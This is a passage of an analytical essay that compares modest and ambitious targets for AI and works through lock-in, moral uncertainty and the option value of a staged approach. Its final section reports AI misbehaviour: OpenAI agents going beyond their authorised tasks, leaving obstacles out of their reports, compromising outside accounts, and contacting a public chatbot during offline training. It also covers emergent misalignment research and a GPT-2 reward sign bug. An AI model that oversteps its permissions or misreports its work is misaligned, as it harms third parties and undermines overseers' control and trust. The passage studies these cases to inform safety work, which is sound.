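Beliefs could also become fixed without anyone planning it. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025) studies a feedback loop in which language models learn from people and people then learn from the models. In its mathematical model, a population that trusts the AI too much can become confident of something false. In its simulations, diversity falls before beliefs settle. In WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT, the researchers found that the variety of concepts declined when new versions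 of the language model came out. They describe this as partial support for the hypothesis, though the decline doesn't show that beliefs have become permanently fixed.

The modest option's extinction risk was lower mainly because its AI systems were kept limited. An AI with the goal "uphold this constitution forever" has an unbounded task and resembles Bostrom's sovereign, except that it protects a modest arrangement. People who use such an AI to make the settlement permanent therefore can't assume that the extinction risk is still 10%.

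### Would it really last?

Many people doubt that anything done this century could shape the world in a million years. Almost everything in past civilisations has changed, so the effects of present choices may also fade. Forethought replies that a roulette wheel is unpredictable while it spins, but the ball still settles in one slot. History could similarly settle if AI removed the old sources of upheaval, such as the deaths of rulers.

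The historical evidence is weaker than the theory. Forethought cites purges as evidence that rulers often try to entrench their beliefs. Pope Innocent III's crusade against the Cathars, a Christian sect in southern France, killed about 200,000 of them, and the sect was gone from Europe by 1350. Mary I of England, another of the examples, burned Protestants and ordered everyone to attend Catholic services, but a few years later Elizabeth I banned the Catholic Mass. The purges show that many rulers will try to lock in their values, but many of their attempts failed.

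Copying an AI exactly doesn't guarantee that it will always reach the same judgements. Forethought compares reloading the original AI to summoning the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton to interpret the US Constitution. The two men disagreed within a few years of its ratification about whether it allowed a national bank. Comparing a working version with a stored copy can show that the working version has changed, but the stored copy may have no clear answer to a question its makers never considered.

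The long-run effect of extinction may also be hard to predict, which is a problem for people who expect the effects of everything else to fade. If humanity died out and most other mammals survived, Forethought thinks it more likely than not that another species would eventually build a civilisation. Even if no species did, there is perhaps a 50% chance that aliens would one day settle this part of the universe. Extinction would then mostly change who lives here, and how much worse it made the long-run future would depend on how good their civilisation was compared with ours. A sceptic who thinks nobody can predict such differences can't easily claim to know that extinction, or an AI takeover, would make the distant future worse.

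Forethought is not confident that lock-in will happen. It expects events this century, mostly other than extinction or AI takeover, to reduce the variance in the future's value by about a third, which would reduce the standard deviation by only about 18%. This estimate is compatible with the derivation above, which concerns uncertainty before the draw. Lock-in makes the early draw matter more, and less uncertainty remains once people know the result.

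Temporary lock-in is less of a gamble. If each arrangement lasted ten periods and was then replaced by a new one, the average quality would have a standard deviation of about 6 instead of 20. But an arrangement that fails so regularly gives people little of the protection against collapse they wanted.

### A bet on a moral view

Even people who know everything that will happen in a settlement may disagree about its worth because they hold different moral views. A free and happy society on Earth might be worth 90 on an easygoing view, 10 on a fussy one, and less than nothing on a view that gives priority to preventing suffering. Making that society permanent therefore means betting that one of these views is right.

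The weight given to suffering can alone determine whether a settlement has any value. A settlement with 100 units of happiness and 10 of suffering is worth 90 if the two count equally. In Forethought's *Better Futures*, MacAskill gives a personal estimate that someone unsure about morality should weight bad things such as suffering four to ten times as heavily as good things. At four times, the settlement is worth 60, and at ten times it is worth nothing.

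An open future doesn't automatically average out moral uncertainty. If digital minds can suffer and every generation exploits them, all the periods share a flaw. Suppose each period's value has a variance of 400, of which 100 comes from a moral question that affects every period alike and 300 varies independently. Averaging over 100 periods cuts the independent part to 3 but leaves the shared part at 100, so the average has a standard deviation of about 10. Keeping the future open reduces the shared part only if later generations discover that they were wrong and change what they do.

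For a worked example, take someone who gives the easygoing and fussy views a 50% chance each. The settlement is worth 90 on one and 10 on the other, so its average is 50, the usual value in the running example. Assume that both views value the near-best future at 100 and extinction at 0. By expected value, nothing changes, and the ambitious option still wins by 60 to 45. If she applies R(p) = p² to her moral uncertainty as well, the modest option has a 90% chance of at least 10 and a 45% chance of 90:

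REU = 0.9² × 10 + 0.45² × 80 = 8.1 + 16.2 = 24.3

The ambitious option scores 36. The settlement's average value hasn't changed, but its dependence on a disputed moral view makes this cautious person prefer the ambitious option.

The result depends on the assumption that the near-best future is worth 100 on both views. An ambitious AI built to follow a single moral theory would also be a bet, probably a larger one. CEV is supposed to avoid this bet, but nobody can yet say whether people's extrapolated wishes would agree.

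### Can we average moral views at all?

Some philosophers reject the calculation. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty*, Brian Weatherson, Elizabeth Harman and Brian Hedden think that what you ought to do depends on the true moral principles and on your evidence about ordinary facts, but not on your beliefs about morality. If they are right, being unsure between the two views doesn't make the settlement a gamble in any sense that affects what we ought to do. Critics reply that we have to decide without knowing which principles are true.

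A simple alternative is to act on whichever theory seems most likely. Someone who is 51% confident in the easygoing view would then value the settlement at 90 and choose the modest option by 81 to 60. If her confidence fell to 49%, she would value it at 10 and choose the ambitious option by 60 to 9. It seems reckless to let such a small shift in confidence decide the future of the world while ignoring a view that is almost as likely.

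Choosing the option most likely to be right doesn't work either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Frank Jackson's case of a doctor whose patient has a minor skin complaint. One drug will almost cure him. Of two others, one will cure him completely and the other will kill him, but she can't tell which is which. She should prescribe the first drug, even though it is certainly not the best of the three. By the same reasoning, a settlement that every plausible view rates at 70 might be better than one that is perfect on some views and terrible on others. But fussy views make such a settlement hard to find.

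These problems lead many philosophers to average the value of each option across moral theories, weighted by how likely each theory is. This requires putting the theories on a common scale. The worked example set both near-best futures at 100, but neither view requires this. Someone might think that far more is at stake if the fussy view is true, and multiply all its values by ten. The near-best future is then worth 100 on the easygoing view and 1,000 on the fussy one, while the settlement is worth 90 on the easygoing view and 100 on the fussy one. On average, the settlement is worth only 17% as much as the near-best future. Multiplying the easygoing view's values by ten instead raises this to 83%.

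The table applies each scale to the running example, with the average value of the near-best future reset to 100.

| Common scale | Settlement | Expected value, Modest | Expected value, Ambitious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near-best future equal on both views | 50 | 45 | 60 |
| Fussy view multiplied by ten | 17 | 16 | 60 |
| Easygoing view multiplied by ten | 83 | 74 | 60 |

The facts about the settlement are the same in every row, and multiplying all of a view's values by ten doesn't change how that view ranks any options. Yet in the last row, the modest option is better even for someone who isn't risk-averse.

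Some philosophers propose choosing a scale by finding common ground between theories. If one theory values only welfare and another values both welfare and beauty, it is natural to assume that a unit of welfare counts equally on both. Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia* links its three utilitarian views this way. The view without limits and the view with only an upper limit agree about how bad suffering is, while the two views with upper limits agree about how good the good futures are. On the resulting scale, the stakes are highest on the view without limits. The method helps little with theories that share no values, such as utilitarianism and Kant's ethics. Others suggest that all moral theories already use one universal scale, but it is hard to see what evidence could show where each theory falls on it.

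One statistical proposal is to rescale the theories so that their values have equal variance across the possible options, which gives each theory equal influence. The answer then depends on how likely we think each option is. If extinction, the settlement and the near-best future count equally, the easygoing and fussy views already have the same variance, and the settlement stays at 50. If we instead weight them at 20%, 79% and 1%, the fussy view has a much smaller variance, because on that view almost everything likely to happen is nearly worthless. Equalising the variances multiplies its values by about 3.6, and the settlement falls to 27. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it is doubtful that there is any principled way to choose such weights.

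Some moral theories don't provide numbers to rescale. Kant's ethics sorts actions into those that satisfy a principle and those that violate it, and doesn't treat murder as ten times as wrong as lying. Someone who takes such theories seriously can't calculate a single average value for a settlement, so she has no single variance to minimise.

### Ants under human protection

A permanent settlement may also exclude goods that nobody living in it can imagine. Conitzer's *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?* illustrates this with imaginary memoirs by humans who serve ants. The humans stand for a superintelligent AI and the ants for us. Conitzer assumes that each kind of alignment is technically possible and asks whether the ants should want it.

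In the opening memoir, humans build bridges for the ants and spear anteaters. They do only tasks that the ants understand, so they never develop a theory of disease, and when ants start dying in large numbers the humans don't know what to do. Later memoirs relax the limits a little at a time. Humans who are allowed to study in their spare time identify a fungus but keep building bridges. Others are allowed only to give the ants information, and they can tell the ants where food is but can't explain infection. Humans limited to actions the ants would recognise lead sick ants away from the colony but aren't allowed to make an antifungal drug, and many colonies collapse.

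These humans resemble bounded AI systems, and their limits prevent some disasters. In another memoir, humans with more freedom and a badly chosen reward find killing anteaters near the colonies so satisfying that they breed them on vast farms. If the ants could understand this, they would think it worse than having no humans at all. But the limits that prevent such farming also rule out the medicine.

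The closest parallel to a locked-in settlement is a memoir in which the humans may do anything except change the Ant Hill, which is sacred. They fill other planets with laboratories, guard against new diseases, meteorites and volcanoes, and plan to move the Earth when the sun becomes dangerous. The ants can count on a very long future exactly like their present. They might have liked to live on other planets, even in slightly different ant hills, but nobody can offer them that, and they can't regret it because they don't know what a planet is.

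In the running example, the ants might value this future at 100 and an informed observer might value it at 1. People who judged their own settlement would be in the ants' position. The two-view calculation wouldn't reveal the problem, because it includes only moral views people have already thought of.

Conitzer admits the analogy is strained. Humans and ants both evolved, whereas people build AI. People also have language and science, so with help they might learn to understand most of what a superintelligence could offer them. He doubts we can be confident of this, since quantum physics still defies intuition a century after its discovery. He also allows that people might reasonably settle for a protected life that leaves many of the universe's opportunities unused, as long as they acknowledge what they are giving up.

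The ambitious alternative appears in the last memoir, where a Council for the Determination of Counterfactual Ant Preferences tries to work out what the ants would want if they understood as much as humans do. It decides, after some controversy, that they would probably like to travel in spaceships at nearly the speed of light, so they could watch other colonies develop faster. Conitzer isn't sure the question has an answer, because ants that could understand the choice would no longer be much like ants. The Council might end up maximising the ants' pleasure minus their pain, but that would reflect its own moral view more than theirs.

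## Can a modest target be a first stage instead of a final settlement?

People who fear a botched ambitious AI but don't want to get stuck with a mediocre settlement could adopt the modest target for now and decide later whether to go further. Arbital's advice to build a task-based AGI first and leave CEV to a second project is one such plan. Whether the plan beats both options in the running example depends on whether people will still be able to go further, how well they will choose, and what might go wrong while they wait.

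### Ways to postpone the choice

Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026) describes a good intermediate state for society, which MacAskill calls a viatopia. A society in this state is on course for a near-best future, although nobody in it yet knows what that future looks like. MacAskill lists things a society would want whatever it later aimed at, such as wealth, scientific knowledge, ways to avoid war and a very low risk of catastrophe, much as a teenager should get a good education even if she doesn't know what career she wants. A viatopia would also keep many futures possible and help people examine their values.

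MacAskill rejects two alternatives. The first is designing a perfect society, because most utopias from Plato's *Republic* onwards now look dystopian. The second is solving urgent problems one at a time, which the philosopher Karl Popper called piecemeal engineering, because it gives no guidance when the problems conflict. For example, speeding up AI could cure diseases sooner, but slowing it down could gain time for better institutions.

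A commenter on the forum version of the essay *What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for?* suggests that well-regulated markets could serve as a viatopia, because they let a good future emerge without anyone designing it. Another commenter replies that even perfect markets guarantee only that nobody can gain without someone else losing, which is compatible with billions of people living in poverty. The result depends on who owns what at the start.

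MacAskill and Ord had earlier proposed a more specific version, the long reflection. Humanity would first reduce the risk of extinction almost to zero, then work out what is valuable before doing anything irreversible, such as settling other star systems. Stocker's *Reflecting on the Long Reflection* quotes MacAskill imagining ten billion people debating these questions for 10,000 years, a tiny part of a future that might last billions of years. Hanson's *‘Long reflection’ is crazy bad idea* (2021) lists proposed lengths from centuries to millions of years.

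Building bounded AI first postpones the decision about whether to give an AI open-ended authority to act on human values. In the meantime, people would rely on what Forethought calls corrigibility and control. A corrigible AI lets people correct it, and a controlled one can't do serious harm even if it tries.

| Proposal | What people postpone | Who keeps the power to decide | What must stay reversible |
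|---|---|---|---|
| Viatopia | Choosing a final form for society | Many groups with different moral views, deciding together | Laws, the distribution of power and claims to resources in space |
| Long reflection | Settling space and other permanent projects | Humanity as a whole, over many generations | Nearly everything except the safeguards against extinction |
| Bounded AI first | Building an AI that acts on human values in full | Whoever may give the AI orders | The AI's goals and authority |

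All of these proposals make something permanent or nearly permanent. MacAskill wants a viatopia to be stable enough that nobody can easily overturn its structures, which means entrenching the rules for changing everything else.

### What the option is worth

Option value is the benefit of being able to decide later, with better information. Suppose people take the modest option in the running example, with its 10% risk of extinction, and the survivors then study whether an ambitious AI would work. We can treat the 60% chance of success as a measure of present ignorance. The design either works or it doesn't, and study will show which. The decision tree then has three endings:

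- The modest stage fails (10%): extinction, worth 0.
- The modest stage succeeds (90%), and people study the ambitious design.
  - It would work (60% of these cases): they go further and get a near-best future, worth 100.
  - It would kill everyone (40% of these cases): they stop and keep the settlement, worth 50.

The expected value is 0.9 × (0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × 50) = 72. With R(p) = p², the score is 0.9² × 50 + 0.54² × 50 = 55.1. Both figures are higher than those for either original option.

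The whole gain comes from what people learn. If they learned nothing and went ahead anyway, their chance of a near-best future would be only 54%, and they would have done better to go ahead at once. The same is true if success depends on luck that study cannot predict. The table shows how the gain shrinks under less favourable assumptions.

| Plan | n = 1 (risk-neutral) | n = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Ambitious at once | 60 | 36 |
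| Modest, as a final settlement | 45 | 40.5 |
| Modest first, then a fully informed choice | 72 | 55.1 |
| As above, but the option has only an 80% chance of surviving | 66.6 | 49.8 |
| As above, but people judge the design correctly only 80% of the time | 63 | 43.6 |
| As above, but waiting adds a 5% risk of extinction | 68.4 | 49.7 |
| All three defects together | 56.4 | 37.4 |

The staged plan is still the best option with any one of these defects alone. With all three, a risk-neutral person should choose the ambitious option immediately, and a cautious person should choose the modest target as a final settlement.

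If everything else goes perfectly, the risk-neutral person prefers a first stage to a final settlement only if the option has more than a 56% chance of surviving. For the cautious person any chance is enough, because on these numbers she loses nothing if people never get to use the option. But she requires better judgement from later decision-makers than the risk-neutral person does, and prefers a final settlement unless they are right about 74% of the time.

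### Who will be choosing?

People in debates about extinction often argue from option value that if we aren't sure humanity's future will be good, we should keep civilisation going, because our descendants can end it later but nobody can bring it back. *The option value argument doesn’t work when it’s most needed*, a forum post, objects that people in the worst futures are unlikely to have the power or the wish to end them. If they did, those futures probably wouldn't have become so bad.

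Brauner and Grosse-Holz reach a similar conclusion about settling space in *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive*. Most of the suffering they expect comes from futures under indifferent or malicious agents, who would make worse choices than we would now. They quote Lukas Gloor, who argues that if thoughtful altruists who are willing to change course end up in charge, people will already have avoided most bad futures by then. He still gives the option to change course some weight, since our descendants may discover facts that change which dangers matter most.

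The decision tree left out such rulers. Suppose there is some chance that, after the modest stage succeeds, the power to go further passes to someone who uses it to create a suffering-filled future worth −100. With everything else at its best, a chance of about 5% is enough to make the cautious person prefer a final settlement without that danger. At about 7%, the risk-neutral person gives up on waiting and chooses the ambitious option.

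Good intentions may not be enough either. A commenter on the post says we would hardly be reassured if paperclip maximisers paused to reflect on whether the paperclips should be green or blue. He thinks many people hold values that worry him nearly as much, such as a wish for retribution. He also thinks the option-value argument works best for someone who expects to make the later choice herself. Someone who prioritises preventing suffering could regard even a careful, well-informed and unanimous decision as a disaster.

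The AI systems people use during the modest stage will affect how well those people choose. MacAskill compares AI advisers to a president's staff, who serve the country better if they have some moral character than if they are yes-men. He therefore wants developers to work on giving AI good values as well as on corrigibility and control. This is a problem for plans that begin with bounded systems, because an AI that merely carries out orders does little to make its users wiser. An AI with a rich understanding of good and evil might do more, but Yudkowsky's argument about near misses is a reason not to build that kind of system early.

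Better AI advice could also shift decision-making power unintentionally. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, MacAskill says he expects people to trust AI advisers increasingly over time and to hand them a growing share of decisions. A handful of companies currently determine how those systems use their discretion. Even if a bounded stage officially left every choice to humanity, a few employees at those companies could end up deciding many of them in practice.

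### Reaching safety without deciding anything

Stocker doubts that humanity could get to a long reflection without first making the choices it was supposed to postpone. Ending the risk of nuclear war might require a world government, or one state with a monopoly on nuclear weapons, and choosing either would be a momentous political decision. MacAskill hopes that people with enhanced intelligence would take part in the debate, but whether to alter human nature is one of its main questions. The Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Long reflection* concludes more generally that safety and keeping choices open trade off against each other throughout, so treating them as successive stages may be a mistake.

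The wait could also end early. If the first group to settle the galaxy can keep what it claims, each group has a reason to leave before the debate ends. The more likely it is that somebody will leave, the less the others gain by staying. Stocker thinks only authoritarian institutions could prevent this. Those who obeyed would give up benefits for the sake of descendants hundreds of generations away. *The Long Reflection as the Great Stagnation* adds that restricting physical progress for so long could damage people's ability to reason and make moral progress, which would defeat the purpose of waiting.

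A much shorter reflection would avoid most of these problems. Stocker cites estimates that all human thinking so far amounts to about 10³⁶ operations, and that a computer the size of a planet could perform 10⁴² every second. If computation can settle moral questions, the debate might take days. But building the computer may be as dangerous as anything the reflection was meant to delay. Stocker also doubts that philosophy is a matter of computation. Aristotle defended slavery because his society depended on it, and the philosophers of a long reflection might defend whatever their own society had done to reach safety.

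These objections are strongest against a pause of thousands of years. A bounded stage of a few decades would be a much smaller burden on people, though they would learn less from it. In the *Better Futures Discussion Thread*, participants disagree about when even a short pause should begin. One wants to stop AI development now, because the early part of the transition offers one-time chances to improve the future, and people could use the pause to work out, for example, how to make AI competent at moral philosophy. Another replies that a pause might be ten times as useful once AI can do much of that work, and would prefer an international pause in two years to one today. He holds this view tentatively, and worries that arguing over the date could make any pause less likely.

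### Aiming for an island you will probably miss

Staged plans keep a near-best future possible, but people may never reach one. The reader who told Moorhouse to improve the ship instead of steering for the island made this point in the same thread, which opened in April 2026. He accepted that near-best futures are rare, and he favours bold reforms of institutions and even of human psychology. But he asked why anyone should aim for a target they will probably miss, since Moorhouse and MacAskill themselves doubt that most people will come to share the right values, or that bargaining between groups will make up for it if they don't.

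Moorhouse conceded that the island analogy is misleading in some ways. Life on board can go well or badly whether or not the ship arrives, and the value of the voyage may depend on the route. He then considered two worries readers might have.

One worry is that the plan most likely to produce a great future may have a lower expected value than other plans. Moorhouse's example is concentrating power on a huge scale and hoping that whoever holds it chooses well. Suppose this gives a 20% chance of a near-best future worth 100 and an 80% chance of one worth nothing, while a gentler plan gives a 10% chance of a near-best future and a 90% chance of a settlement worth 50. Concentrating power is twice as likely to produce a near-best future, but its expected value is 20, compared with 55 for the gentler plan. Moorhouse finds this worry fairly plausible, but he doesn't think anyone recommends maximising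 the chance of a great future regardless of the other consequences. Asking whether an action makes great futures more likely is only a rule of thumb for finding actions with high expected value.

The other worry is that the plan with the highest expected value may itself be a desperate gamble, with a slim chance of a great future and a mediocre or bad one otherwise. Moorhouse has some sympathy with this too, but he answers that the action with the highest expected value need not be the right one. Consequentialists, who judge actions by their outcomes, more or less have to treat the two as the same, but he and MacAskill don't claim that everyone should. Someone can therefore agree that the ambitious option is worth 60 and the modest one 45, and still think it wrong to gamble with everyone's lives. She would still need a rule, such as Buchak's, for deciding which gambles to refuse.

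Moorhouse hopes the disagreement matters little in practice, because aiming for a great future and improving gradually on the likely one may involve similar steps. Avoiding concentrated power, for instance, seems good for both. If he is right, people can start on a modest first stage without agreeing on what comes after it.

### When the nearest improvement leads away from the ideal

In reply, the reader recommended a book that gives a reason for doubt, *The Tyranny of the Ideal* (2016) by the philosopher Gerald Gaus. Gaus argued that people must often choose between a fairly certain improvement close at hand and a much less certain ideal. "The Choice", as he called it, is hardest when the best available improvement takes society further from the ideal.

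Gaus (2018), replying to critics of the book, imagines a society that can run each of four things (public goods, private goods, incomes and jobs) by market, bureaucracy or democratic vote, which gives 81 possible arrangements. At present a bureaucracy provides public goods and markets handle the rest. A socialist scores this arrangement at 50 and gives 100 to her ideal, in which markets supply private goods and people vote on everything else.

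Voting on public goods would bring the society one step closer to her ideal, but the score might fall to 40, because the rich would control the votes while markets still set incomes. Letting a bureaucracy set incomes might raise the score to 60, but it would put experts in charge and take the society further from self-government. The more such institutions affect one another, the more certain it is that people will have to choose between raising the score and moving closer to the ideal.

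A bounded first stage could present the same problem. A worldwide authority that monitored every large computer might immediately cut the risk of extinction but make a free and varied civilisation harder to reach. MacAskill's list assumes that some goods help whatever the destination, but a low risk of catastrophe may not be one of them if people have to build such an authority to get it. Gaus's work also counts against heading straight for an ideal. He thinks people who came closer to their ideal would almost certainly reassess it drastically, because nobody can reliably predict how a very different society would work. That is a reason to keep the destination open, as MacAskill proposes.

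Räikkä (2017), in *Gaus on Ideal Justice*, replies that people often don't have to choose, because they can pursue both aims. A school principal can look for ways to end bullying altogether and also for the best way to handle the cases that will occur in the meantime. In his example, she appoints a committee for each task, and the aims conflict only because the money runs out before either committee has finished.

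AI developers could build bounded systems while others study how to specify human values. This approach works less well when one choice rules out the other. For example, a government either sets up a global monitoring authority or it doesn't, and forming separate committees won't resolve that conflict.

### Temporary arrangements that stay

MacAskill recommends that major new laws and institutions expire unless people renew them, perhaps after 20 years or after AI systems have done a certain amount of computation. Thomas Jefferson held that every constitution naturally expires after 19 years, because the earth belongs to the living. Intelsat, the international project that built the first global network of communications satellites, shows that temporary arrangements can work. It began under interim agreements. Its members began negotiating permanent ones after five years, and these took effect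 four years later. The interim terms helped persuade countries other than the United States to join.

One success with satellites is weak evidence about power over advanced AI. MacAskill warns that rivals might spend enormous resources competing for influence whenever an agreement came up for renewal. Rulers who secure a few years in power may use that time to secure more, a process he calls lock-in escape velocity. Fast progress in AI would give them good reasons for emergency measures, such as mass surveillance to stop people from making biological weapons. The same surveillance would help them stay in office after their term ended.

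Suppose the people in power have a 10% chance of refusing to reopen the question at each renewal. After 114 years on Jefferson's schedule, the option's chance of surviving would fall below the 56% that a risk-neutral person needs. To keep it above 56% through 10,000 years of reflection, the chance of refusal would have to be about 0.1% or less per renewal. Longer terms would give rulers fewer occasions to refuse, but would also leave mistakes in place for longer.

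The cautious person seems to have less to fear under the tree's assumption that people who lose the option keep a settlement worth 50. But rulers who refuse to end an emergency may preserve something much worse than a settlement designed to last. If the frozen arrangement is worth only 20, even with perfect judgement and no hazard while waiting, the cautious person should prefer the final settlement unless the option has at least a 79% chance of surviving. Below 71%, the staged plan also scores lower than the ambitious option.

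## What do present AI systems show about how each kind of target fails?

A staged plan works only if the bounded system stays bounded while people study the ambitious alternative. Nobody has built a CEV system or a task-based AGI, so there are no measured rates to replace the invented 40% and 10% in the running example. The nearest evidence comes from language models. Developers train them to behave well in general, which is a little like giving them values. Developers also deploy them as agents, which carry out long tasks with tools such as a web browser or code editor, and expect them to do only what their users have authorised.

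### A reversed reward in GPT-2

Yudkowsky's worry about a minus sign in front of human values has a small precedent. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, describe how they trained GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, to continue excerpts from books in a positive and happy style. The training had three steps:

1. GPT-2 wrote four continuations of an excerpt, and a paid labeller picked the happiest. About 5,000 of these choices were enough.
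2. A second network, the reward model, learned to predict the labellers' choices and gave each continuation a score, r.
3. The researchers trained GPT-2 to earn a high score, minus a penalty for drifting away from the way it originally wrote.

For a continuation to which the original model gives probability ρ and the model in training gives probability π, the quantity to maximise was

R = r − β × log(π/ρ),

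where β sets the strength of the penalty. Without the penalty, the model found high-scoring nonsense. One sample included the words "sound flowed instantly easily easily easily".

During the project, a code change reversed the sign of the reward. That would usually produce gibberish, because it also reverses the penalty for drifting away from natural language and so rewards the model for drifting. But the same bug reversed the penalty's sign a second time, which restored the penalty. GPT-2 was now maximising −r − β × log(π/ρ), so it was being trained to write the lowest-scoring text it could in fluent English. The instructions told labellers to rate sexually explicit text very low, and the model soon wrote nothing else, even when the excerpt it was given was innocent. The researchers were asleep and found out only after training had finished. They suggest that labellers should have something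 like the cord that lets any worker in a Toyota factory stop the production line.

This bug supports two steps of Yudkowsky's argument. Sign errors do get into code written by competent people, and a system that has learned what people prefer can use the same knowledge to find what they least want. Ziegler and colleagues report only one such bug, and nobody has counted the similar training runs that went well, so we can't tell how often this happens. The output would also have been gibberish, rather than harmful, without a second reversal.

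The output was the worst thing on the labellers' scale, but far from the worst thing people can imagine. The instructions ranked explicit text lowest, much as Yudkowsky's decoy ranks a meaningless string of characters lowest. If the reward had been based on everything people value, its lowest-scoring outcome would have been far worse. Because GPT-2 could only write text, the researchers could fix the code and train it again when they woke up.

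### Emergent misalignment

A model can also go wrong because of its training data. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned a language model, meaning they trained it further, on a small set of examples of computer code with security holes. The model then gave misaligned answers to questions that had nothing to do with code, an effect now called emergent misalignment.

*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) puts the rate of misaligned answers in that experiment at 20% on eight selected questions and 6% on 48 questions that the researchers had registered in advance. The 6% is the better guide, because registering the questions beforehand kept the researchers from picking the most striking ones. Betley and colleagues also fine-tuned a model on the same faulty code presented as material for a security course, and most of the broad misalignment disappeared, so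 the flaws in the code can't have been the whole cause. The model seems to have learned something about why a person would write such code.

The broad change has two competing explanations. One is that the model infers from the bad examples that their author is careless or malicious, and then imitates such a person on every subject. The other is that the change is a by-product of training, because some of the internal adjustments that help with the narrow task also affect unrelated behaviour.

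*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* tests both on Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, a fairly small open model. The researchers found a group of directions in the model's internal activity that existed before any fine-tuning and seemed to carry a persona. Removing these directions from the activity throughout fine-tuning cut the rate of misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero. When the researchers added the directions to a model that had not been fine-tuned, the rate rose with the strength of the addition, to as much as 45.4%. Blocking the same directions in the weight updates barely changed the rate, which was 26.6%. These results count against the by-product explanation, though only for one model.

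The result matters for ambitious targets because the bad persona was already in the model before fine-tuning. A model that learns from human writing learns what malicious people are like, and a modest amount of the wrong training can bring that out. But unlike an AI with a reversed sign, the fine-tuned models weren't pursuing the opposite of human values, since 94% of their answers to the 48 questions weren't misaligned.

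The evidence also counts against modest targets. Someone building a bounded system might well train a general model on one narrow job, which is the kind of training that produced the broad change. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports a case with a larger model, Llama-3.3-70B. Fine-tuning on risky financial data raised its rate of misaligned answers from zero to 40.7%, and its score on a separate honesty test fell from 56.3% to 46.2%.

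The researchers then tried to repair the model by pushing its internal activity towards honesty, using a direction taken from the undamaged version. Honesty rose to 79.4% with one method and 74.6% with another, both higher than before the damage. But between a fifth and a quarter of the model's answers were still misaligned, so making a damaged model honest evidently doesn't restore the rest of its character.

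The damage is also hard to avoid by adjusting the training. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) tried different learning schedules and found no strong run that learned the narrow task equally well and stayed better aligned. However, they could predict how well aligned the model's answers would be after fine-tuning from its internal activity on the test questions beforehand. If that holds more widely, developers could get some warning of where a model is likely to go wrong.

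These percentages can't be compared closely. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), a benchmark from November, notes that the effect appears across model families, sizes and fine-tuning methods, but that the measured rate shifts substantially when a different judge or threshold scores the same answers. A single rate can also mix misalignment with a general loss of ability, so the benchmark measures eight kinds of bad behaviour separately and compares each damaged model with one that had similar but harmless training.

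### Agents that exceeded their authority

OpenAI found over much of 2026 that it isn't easy to teach an AI system to do only what it is authorised to do, though this looks much easier than teaching it good values.

In July, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reported that GPT-5.6 went beyond what users intended more often than GPT-5.5, sometimes taking actions nobody had asked for, though the absolute rates were low. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) states that GPT-6 Astra, released in September, was better at staying within its authorised scope. In a simulation based on more than 54,000 of the company's own coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest model of the previous generation.

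The trend then reversed with GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI had planned to release in October but shelved in late September after internal tests. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model tended to go beyond its authorised tasks without checking back, and that in some tests it didn't accurately disclose what it had done. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* adds that it sometimes relied on external tools when doing so was unsafe.

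According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, the model was also less prone to "model laziness", in which an AI stops before it has finished a difficult task. This improvement may help explain the trouble. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it was hard to find the right balance between pushing through obstacles and staying within scope. An agent has to persist through difficulties to be useful, but training it to do so may lead it to treat a missing permission as another obstacle to get past.

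OpenAI released the next version, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the blogger thezvi quotes OpenAI's finding that the model performed much like GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave known obstacles out of its reports. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a page on "blocker deception".

| Model | Month in 2026 | Result on scope and reporting | Decision |
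|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | July | Exceeded users' intent more than GPT-5.5, at low rates | Released |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | Stayed in scope better than GPT-5.6 | Released |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | September | Acted without asking, and reported its actions less accurately | Shelved |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | Similar to GPT-6 Astra on most tests, but omitted more obstacles from its reports | Released |

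Four models are too few to establish a trend, but they show that greater ability doesn't automatically make a model obedient, and that developers can lose obedience after achieving it. They also show a modest target working in one respect as its defenders hope, since OpenAI noticed the fault in GPT-6.1 before release and withheld the model, which is possible only while people can still correct their systems.

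The lapses also affected systems outside tests. Over the summer, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation compromised external accounts and got into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while trying to complete their assignment. California sued OpenAI in November. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the state's attorney general, who called the incident just one of 80 showing a "loss of control". No court has yet tested the lawsuit's allegation.

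The Hugging Face incident is relevant to the modest target because the agents had a bounded task. An agent with a limited task can still use means that nobody restricted. To restrict the means too, designers have to specify which systems, accounts and side effects are off limits, and that list starts to include a good deal of what people care about.

On 20 September another agent, which was supposed to work offline during training, contacted a public chatbot. Mint reports that monitoring software alerted OpenAI after 15 minutes and that the training run stopped about two and a half hours later. That is an improvement on 2019, when nobody noticed until the run was over, but a fast and capable system could do a lot in two and a half hours. OpenAI then halted training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. It resumed training only after cutting off the models' internet access,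 according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). This built the boundary into the models' environment, so OpenAI relied less on the models to respect it. The precaution is sensible, but an agent without internet access can't do many of the jobs people want agents for.

### Low rates and rare disasters

OpenAI describes GPT-5.6's rates of overstepping as low, and they may be low enough for a coding assistant. But a modest settlement would depend on a system that carried out enormous numbers of tasks, some of which could do irreversible harm.

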